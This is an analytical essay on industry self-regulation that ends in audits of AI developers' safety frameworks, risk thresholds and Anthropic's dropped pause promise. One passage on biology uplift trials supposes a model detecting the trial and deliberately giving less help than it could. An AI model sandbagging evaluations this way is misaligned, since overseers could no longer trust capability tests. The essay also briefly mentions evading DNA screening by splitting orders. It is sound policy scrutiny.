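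In April 2024 the US government issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. Any supplier that wanted those customers would have had to screen its orders, whether or not it belonged to the consortium. In October 2026 the framework would also have reduced the shortest sequence that suppliers must screen from 200 letters to 50, which would have made it harder to evade screening by splitting an order.

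President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a replacement, so the United States entered 2026 with no general legal duty to screen. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening. The European Commission had proposed a similar duty in its Biotech Act in December 2025. Many companies in the industry supported common rules, which would make their competitors pay for screening too.

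This case is the best support so far for the claim about outsiders. The members' restraint means an attacker needs more effort and skill, but a few willing suppliers can undo much of that benefit. In the car case, the harm came from the sum of all the carmakers' emissions, so a small outsider could add only a small part of it.

### The ozone treaty and its trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. Every country had a reason to leave the cuts to others, but governments set limits and later tightened them into a complete phase-out.

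The negotiators used trade restrictions to penalize countries that stayed outside the ozone treaty. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from these countries from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The bans could also cover goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans by proving that it met the same limits, so the penalty depended more on what a country did than on whether it had joined. Because members accounted for most of the world market, an outsider risked losing its suppliers and customers.

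Developing countries also received ten extra years to meet the main limits and, from 1991, money from a shared fund to pay for the change. Every country recognised by the United Nations had joined by 2009. Economists who study coalitions consider the trade bans an important reason that countries joined.

Industry's interests helped ozone protection. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for years before it came to support international limits in 1986. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, and a worldwide limit protected that market from cheaper CFCs. Costs were manageable because substitutes existed or were close to ready. Without them, an agreement to give up CFCs would have had much less support.

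Universal membership did not stop cheating. Countries were supposed to have ended nearly all CFC production by 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, reported that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. The team calculated that annual emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25 per cent, higher than in the previous decade. Old refrigerators and buildings still leaked the chemical, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so somebody had probably started making it again.

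In 2019 a second group, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, traced much of the increase to eastern China. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded high concentrations when the wind came from that direction. Using weather models to trace the air's path, the researchers estimated that the region's annual emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

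Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and improved their monitoring. Emissions from eastern China fell, and global emissions dropped sharply, returning by 2019 to about their 2008 to 2012 level. The timing strongly suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, though the scientists could not tell why each factory stopped.

China was a member of the treaty throughout. The trade ban was designed for governments that refused to join, so it could not stop factories from breaking the law inside a member state. This limit mattered less because foreign scientists could measure the gas in the atmosphere without China's permission, and the Chinese government could shut the factories once it decided to act. Even so, the violation had continued for about five years before scientists reported it.

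### Conditions for success and the choice of cases

Andrew King, one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care, compared several self-regulation schemes. From this comparison, he argues that a scheme needs credible sanctions, stakeholders who understand it, open information and checks by third parties, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*.

The five cases support the need for sanctions. In the two more successful cases, nuclear power and ozone protection, a government backed the penalty. A nuclear operator could face higher insurance premiums, angry peers and the loss of its licence, and a country outside the ozone treaty could lose much of its trade. In the other three, the banks could withdraw from supervision, no individual carmaker was penalised for missing the target, and a DNA company risked little more than losing its membership.

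These cases give less support to relying on public information alone. The carmakers' slow progress was public for years, and they still did not meet their target on time. INPO kept its grades from the public, but insurers and chief executives saw them and could act on them. Getting results to someone with the expertise and power to respond seems to matter more than publishing them.

The Bear Stearns case shows that a limit must also measure the right danger, a condition missing from King's list. Stronger penalties for breaking the liquidity rule would not have helped, since the bank complied with it. The car industry's laboratory tests had a similar weakness. A frontier AI developer could have the same problem even if it kept every promise it made.

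In the successful cases, safety was also unusually profitable. Well-run reactors earned more, and the largest CFC maker could sell the substitutes. These cases show that companies can cooperate on safety when it is profitable or when a regulator makes carelessness expensive. They reveal little about whether a company would keep a costly promise that no law required.

Five cases are too few to generalise from, especially when the author already knows how each one ended. Failures can be over-represented because bank collapses and missed targets produce inquiries, while a voluntary scheme that prevents accidents may leave hardly any record. Successes can be over-represented too. Simpson and colleagues examined two industries where safety had improved and industry bodies had played an important part. Behrens and Özcan chose four sectors partly because they had well-developed systems for assessing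 risk. These are reasonable ways to find practices worth copying, but not to measure how often those practices fail.

Even if the cases were selected fairly, there would be too many possible explanations for their results. INPO had peer inspections, a mutual insurer, a strong regulator and members that rarely competed, and no comparable industry had just one of these. Researchers could test self-regulation better by listing all the voluntary safety schemes started in a given period and defining success before looking at the results. The definition can change the conclusion, as it does for Responsible Care, which did more for share prices than for emissions.

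## Audits of AI companies' written thresholds and promises

Researchers could judge the chemical industry's programme by its members' emissions and accidents. AI developers offer much less to measure, so most audits so far examine what the companies have written in their safety frameworks or promised to governments. A close reading can show whether a company has stated a limit, how firmly it has committed to it and whether it later loosened the wording, but it is much harder to establish how strict the limit is.

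### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Its researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company looks for risks, how it measures them against a stated limit, how it reduces them and who inside the company decides. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 per cent, if it left the subject out, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary provision.

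Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind got 20 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8.

| Area | Median company | Highest-scoring company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Measuring risks against a limit | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
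| Governing decisions | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

In the last column, SaferAI lists the best score any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion. A company that adopted all the top-scoring provisions would score 54 per cent, three times the median. At least one company has already published each of these provisions, so the others cannot easily claim that such provisions are impossible to write.

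The gap is weaker evidence that a leading developer could carry out all of these provisions. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counted as leading in capability. A company with less capable models can easily promise strict safeguards if it doesn't expect to need them soon. Taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion also favours scores that were mistakenly generous, so 54 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

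SaferAI accepts the objection that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop these practices, and calls its benchmark aspirational. The objection is strongest for measuring risks, where even the combined framework reaches only 39 per cent and some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. It is much weaker for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without solving any scientific problem. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

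The exact ranking is less reliable. SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which then came third with 24 per cent. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them. The ranking also depends on the evidence considered. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers matters outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute's newer index, from July 2026, also looks well beyond the frameworks. It found that they were fuller but still had some of the same gaps.

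### Limits without a probability

SaferAI gives, as one example of a complete risk threshold, a yearly chance below 1 per cent of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies had published such a limit. All scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would accept, and most scored below 10 per cent.

Several companies described the harm but not its probability. For misuse, xAI set a limit of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It set no such limit for losing control of an AI system. Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, for listing the outcomes it would try to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

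A threshold that describes a harm without stating an acceptable probability leaves the company free to decide how much risk to take. One developer might accept a one in a million chance per year of causing 100 deaths and another a one in ten chance, and both could publish the same description of the harm.

No company explained how it had chosen its limit, and almost none mentioned outside advice on the choice. No company had set a numerical target for its safeguards either, such as a promise that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round a model's refusals would succeed.

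SaferAI checked whether a framework contained a threshold and how clearly the company had defined it, so a precise threshold that was far too lenient could still have scored well. The scores show that outsiders usually can't work out how much danger a company would accept, but they don't show that companies set lenient limits. Both a lenient company and a cautious one that doesn't know how to quantify the risk can use that obscurity.

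### From "would" to "may"

METR found that most of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment or development, but when SaferAI scored how clear and binding these promises were, it gave no company more than half marks. OpenAI had firmly promised to halt development at its Critical threshold but had not addressed withdrawing a model already in use. xAI's promise was less firm. It wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it could find such a risk and leave the system running without breaking the promise.

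Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and both weakened some of their promises. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders fuller versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with a statement that it "may notify" them.

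Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, it promised to update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through further testing and new work on threats. In version 3.0, it said it may do so if monitoring after release makes this seem necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". In its threshold for automated research, it replaced the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace with a reference to "historical rates".

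Some vagueness reflects honest uncertainty. Google DeepMind may have decided that a doubling was the wrong figure, and a vague statement can be better than a precise one the company no longer believes. But a company that stops naming the committee that makes its decisions, or makes a call to the police optional, is choosing how far to bind itself, and uncertainty about AI does not explain that choice.

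A company can also tighten its internal practice while loosening its public text. SaferAI could not rule this out, and neither company had clearly justified the changes. The timing of one change at xAI is harder to excuse. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored above those thresholds on cyber tests. In August, xAI published the final framework without them. This is the clearest instance in the audit of a company removing a limit around the time its model passed it, although the draft was not yet a binding policy and xAI may have had other reasons to drop the figures.

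### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of the cyber thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI:

| Company and version | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
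| OpenAI, April 2025, High | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | The model finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger. Neither of the other two companies has a counterpart to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

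Differences between companies' thresholds had practical consequences in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tests how far a model can get on its own in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and created a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and, in the judgment of Anterola and colleagues, met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required no response. The company could still take precautions, but outsiders had no written rule to hold it to.

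Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which stronger safeguards would begin once a model with a fixed computing budget had a success rate clearly above zero on the full simulated attack. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so crossing this threshold would mark a real change in ability. The threshold also needs careful testing, because two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. A model that fails every time on one budget may succeed on a larger one, so a company that chose its own budget could partly determine its result.

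### Putting a price on cyber risk

Anterola and colleagues also tried to express the cyber thresholds in monetary terms by multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate and the harm from each success. They estimated the damage that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add each year if the public could use it freely.

One part of the calculation concerns ransomware and similar attacks on large organisations. Without AI, the model assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed, at a cost of $4 million each. AI adds 10 per cent more attempts, and 60 per cent of the additional attempts succeed. The added harm is

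0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The total across ten types of attack is $67.9 billion. To bring it below $1 billion, a company would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5 per cent of its level under open public access. Auditors can test whether a company meets that target. A company that restricts a model to trusted customers would have to show how many criminals can still use it.

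These numbers are very uncertain. The 60 per cent success rate comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in the simulated attack. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied separate estimates for each phase of an attack, they got 8.4 per cent, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The $12 billion could also be too low, because the calculation applies the 60 per cent rate only to the additional attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 per cent, the added harm would be $32 billion.

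The total does little to separate unusually dangerous models from ordinary ones. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about fifty times the $1 billion benchmark, nearly all of it through common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The calculation leaves out the help that AI gives defenders, which may be greatest against these crimes. The benchmark is also a loose comparison, because it comes from laws about a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of incidents.

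Anterola and colleagues therefore do not base their proposed minimum on the dollar figures. The exercise is most useful for showing which facts a company would need to disclose before anyone could check its judgment of the risk.

### Why biology has no common minimum

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are much more alike than their cyber thresholds. Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, OpenAI to novices, and Google DeepMind to actors with low to medium resources. Anterola and colleagues still could not set a common minimum, because sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide a useful record of the three quantities in their formula: how often people attempt such attacks, how often the attempts succeed and how many people they kill. Researchers can use reports of real break-ins to correct their estimates of cyber risk, but for biological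 risk they have only expert opinion.

An attack also has several stages, which adds to the difficulty. Anterola and colleagues divide it into six, including planning, obtaining materials, preparing the agent and releasing it, and multiply the chances of success at each. If, to use invented figures, planning succeeds 90 per cent of the time and everything after it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the whole attack has a 0.9 per cent chance of success. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise that only to 1 per cent, while one that doubled the chance of success in the later stages would raise it to 1.8 per cent.

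Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and leading models already score near the top on some of them. No agreed test measures how much AI helps with the later stages, preparing and releasing an agent. These stages may become easier as AI systems take over more laboratory work, so an estimate of low risk can go out of date.

Anthropic has come closest to testing most of the process, in trials that compare experts' plans with and without a model's help. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so chance could explain both the rise towards 2 and the drop. A model might also detect the trial and give less help than it could. Other researchers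 cannot repeat these trials independently.

The vague wording in biology therefore probably reflects real ignorance. Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that, for its lower threshold, "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

### The speed of automated research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all define their thresholds for automated AI research by how much AI speeds up progress. OpenAI's threshold is five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold in April 2026 was a doubling of the pace, which it explained as two years of progress in one. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's threshold is fifteen months of progress in three, so both thresholds amount to one extra year of progress. Google DeepMind gives no figure, so almost any number fits its wording.

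Anterola and colleagues proposed the fivefold version as a common minimum and checked it against Mythos Preview. On a combined measure of benchmark results, Anthropic's leading model had gained 16 points in 134 days, about 2.7 times the earlier pace and well short of five. But a year at that pace would be more than a doubling, which would meet the speed requirement in Anthropic's version. Two rules that look equivalent on paper can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model. Anthropic also required that automation plausibly explain much of the increase, which benchmark scores cannot establish.

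### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several companies have written marginal risk into their frameworks, so that what they must do depends partly on what other companies have released. SaferAI quoted the relevant wording from the versions it examined:

| Company | Wording | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Weaker protection if a rival develops the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards |
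| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" | Releasing a dangerous model if it adds little to the danger from rivals' models |
| Meta | "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" | Treating a model as below the threshold if other tools already make the same attack possible |

OpenAI has a marginal-risk clause too. Google DeepMind's was new in version 3.0.

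Meta's clause can keep a dangerous model from ever reaching the threshold, while Anthropic's lets the company weaken its protections for a model that has reached it. Anthropic may do this only on the condition that it publicly acknowledges the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and puts significant effort into persuading the US government to act. This condition makes the clause harder to use quietly but does not reduce the risk from the model.

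The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, has defended this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. This is a fair concern, but it doesn't require a baseline that moves with each rival's release. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its newest threshold for novel biological weapons. Neither baseline would change if a rival released a reckless model, and a company can use such a baseline and still count only the danger that AI adds.

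Competitor clauses can also make a company stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The European carmakers attached a similar condition to their emissions promise. Such conditions are a sensible answer to free riding, but the stricter rules may not apply if a single rival refuses to follow them or Anthropic cannot verify that rival's conduct.

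### Changes since the audits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) scored highest in SaferAI's study, but the company replaced it in February 2026. Under that version, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI, which came second, was rewriting its own framework by August. The scores therefore describe the industry's promises in 2025 better than its current ones.

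Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause even if other developers did not, a change Anthropic attributed to competition. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" of the industry-wide recommendations. Its stated aim has also changed, from keeping risk below an acceptable level to ensuring that the benefits of its models exceed their costs. A very profitable or useful model could meet the new aim at a level of risk that the old one would have ruled out.

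Anthropic also moved some of its thresholds. In April 2026, its upper biological threshold covered models that could "significantly help" teams of experts make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By July, it covered models that could replace scarce specialists (perhaps a few hundred people worldwide) for a well-funded team making weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model must now be more capable to meet the threshold, but the weapon can be less damaging, so the new threshold isn't simply stricter or looser.

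Anthropic had signalled this change. According to Anterola and colleagues, it wrote in April that "many models already" gave significant help of this kind if the text was read literally, and that it would probably revise the text because the wording did not match the danger it had in mind. Anthropic may be right about the wording, and the new version is clearer, but the company itself decided whether its models were too dangerous or its threshold was in the wrong place.

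Anthropic made its threshold for automated research harder to reach. In April, it compared progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to be double the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. The trend had to seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas "could" had previously been enough. A stricter comparison reduces false alarms, since progress sometimes speeds up for ordinary reasons, but it also delays the safeguards if the alarm is real.

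In return for the weaker promises, Anthropic added regular Risk Reports, public safety goals and a plan for outside experts to review some of the reports. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considers the reports valuable but notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

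This is a reasonable defence of admitting that a promise has become unrealistic. But it does little for anyone who relied on the promise, and it gives companies no reason to be careful about what they promise next time. Anthropic now writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, before most of the frameworks existed, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding people who report flaws and publishing what models can and cannot do. Researchers can check actions like these more easily than compliance with a threshold that perhaps no model has reached.

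Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept its promises. Two researchers answered every question independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team discussed the answers on which they disagreed.

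OpenAI scored 83 per cent, with evidence on 25 of the 30 questions. Anthropic scored 80 per cent and Google 77, while the average was 53. Apple came last with 13 per cent. It had signed only about five months before the cut-off, while most other signatories had signed more than fifteen months before it.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure fits the company scores they report.) Eleven companies had published no qualifying evidence that they protected their weights, and no company had published evidence on all three questions. The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

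A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept several of the others without disclosing it. Security is the clearest example, because publishing too much about how a company guards its weights could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed something useful about their security, which makes it harder to justify eleven other companies disclosing nothing.

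High scores also call for caution. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without models that generate either automatically received the full score. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 per cent. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

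The pattern gives some support to the claim that companies neglect promises that cost them money. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Far fewer could show that they had paid for strong security or invited outsiders to look for flaws. Secrecy explains part of the security result but little of the lack of invitations to outsiders, since a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to advertise those rewards.

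An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review* used a different method and reached similar conclusions. In 2024 the magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered. It found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Both checks are weakened by their reliance on information from the companies themselves.

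### Written promises and actual conduct

OpenAI scored 83 per cent in one audit and 33 per cent in the other, largely because the audits measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for a reasonable step towards a loosely worded promise, while SaferAI compared detailed procedures with an ideal from older industries. Neither score measures how safe OpenAI's models are.

An auditor who reads only public documents will overrate companies that break their promises and underrate those that do more than they publish. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and risks, despite having promised to share evaluation results. Another company may run careful internal checks but publish little about them, perhaps because its lawyers fear that a detailed promise could be used against it.

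The wording of a company's framework affects how far others can hold the company to it. Some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a regulator can enforce very little if a company has promised only that it "may" act. Precise wording also helps employees, who can point to a rule when a manager wants to ignore it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it. They also want the reports to make clear whether the promise changed the company's behaviour. Existing audits cannot show this, so a company could earn a perfect score by promising only what it already planned to do.

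## What AI companies did when restraint became costly

A promise to stop places little burden on a company until it would have to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI both came close to that point in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, having never announced a pause under it. OpenAI found that a model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, began releasing a restricted version two days later, and then shelved the planned release of the next model.

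### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training, delay a release or do both whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It sorted those measures into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels and placed its models at level 2. Level 3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

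The policy included a safety margin. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It aimed to design tests that gave a warning at about a sixth of the level that worried it. If the danger began at 600 units, the tests would give a warning at 100. A model that raised no alarm at 99 would next be tested at 396, still well below 600.

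Anthropic promised that if a test gave a warning before the stronger safeguards were ready, it would stop training while it worked out how dangerous the model was. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock away its parameters and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic would not count other companies' language models when it measured the risk from its own, even if they were just as dangerous, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". This might arise if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

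In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called its promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), released in October 2024, kept the basic commitment but, as GovAI explains, widened the exception into the competitor clause. This clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, so an ordinary commercial company could now trigger the exception. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own models "would be small" in such a case, which is the marginal-risk argument it had rejected in 2023.

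Anthropic also gave itself more ways to avoid a pause. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold margin with more general requirements and lengthened the maximum gap between full tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Under version 2.2, if the required safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic would withdraw a model or delete its parameters only if those measures failed, and it expected to do so rarely. It would still pause training of any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

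Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the level 3 security standard. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who could get access to the systems that handle a model's parameters. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to trick a released one into helping them. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied its level 3 protections.

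### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

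Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. The thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It also thought one company alone might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. It cited RAND, a research institute, which had judged its own strictest security standard "currently not possible".

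These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could build the safeguards, but weaker reasons to drop the pause, because Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not build them. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". If it had, the exception in version 2.2 would already have allowed Anthropic to continue.

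Anthropic kept its level 3 protections, which it wrote that it had introduced "at reasonable costs", and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It gave up the same promise for higher levels, where keeping it might have required the company to pause development. This is consistent with the view that companies abandon self-regulation when it demands large sacrifices, but also with a sincere belief that pausing alone would do no good. In Gan's simulations, whether that belief is right depends largely on whether the danger ends when the first developer finishes.

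Anthropic replaced the general promise with two narrower ones. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. Under the first, Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close behind. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one rival with such a model has not contained the risk.

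| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause | Effect of a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures | None, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | When neither the required safeguards nor equivalent interim measures were in place | Anthropic might lower its safeguards |
| 3.0 to 3.4, from February 2026 | For "highly capable" models, if it has a clear lead or all close rivals have strong safeguards | No promise to pause in a close race |

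Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026 without restoring the old promise. In version 3.1, the company added that it might pause in other situations too. In version 3.4 (2026), it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its own judgment at the time.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. He defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He has a large personal stake in the company, since he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

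Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He had hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and increase agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal also suggested that companies could allow themselves an exception to their commitments if reckless rivals pressed ahead, as long as they openly admitted that their own work was no longer safe.

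He also thinks the old rule gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. The company expected that its models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years. It saw no way to protect them from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its business so severely that the effect would be similar. Employees therefore had a reason to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold. This is a serious objection to strict rules that a company applies to itself, but it could equally be a reason to let somebody else decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic recommends this for the industry but has not arranged it for itself.

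Karnofsky thinks a commitment works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His main example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Researchers had to build filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, engineers had to run them cheaply inside the product, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. He believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without the policy. His account is some of the better evidence that a voluntary rule can change what a company does, although he advised on carrying out the rule.

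Karnofsky, who helped design the promises, also wrote that he did not expect such a policy to make any frontier developer pause or slow down much on its own. He saw little harm in Anthropic admitting this.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked version 3.0 at first and became more favourable after studying it. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would let rivals overtake it. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers, which they thought was best. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

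They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning, and they did not think a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also listed modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These would have burdened Anthropic relatively little, so the collective-action argument does not explain why it left them out.

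Other critics were harsher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later explained that he had meant it was clear what the conditions were, and that he had not promised they would never change.

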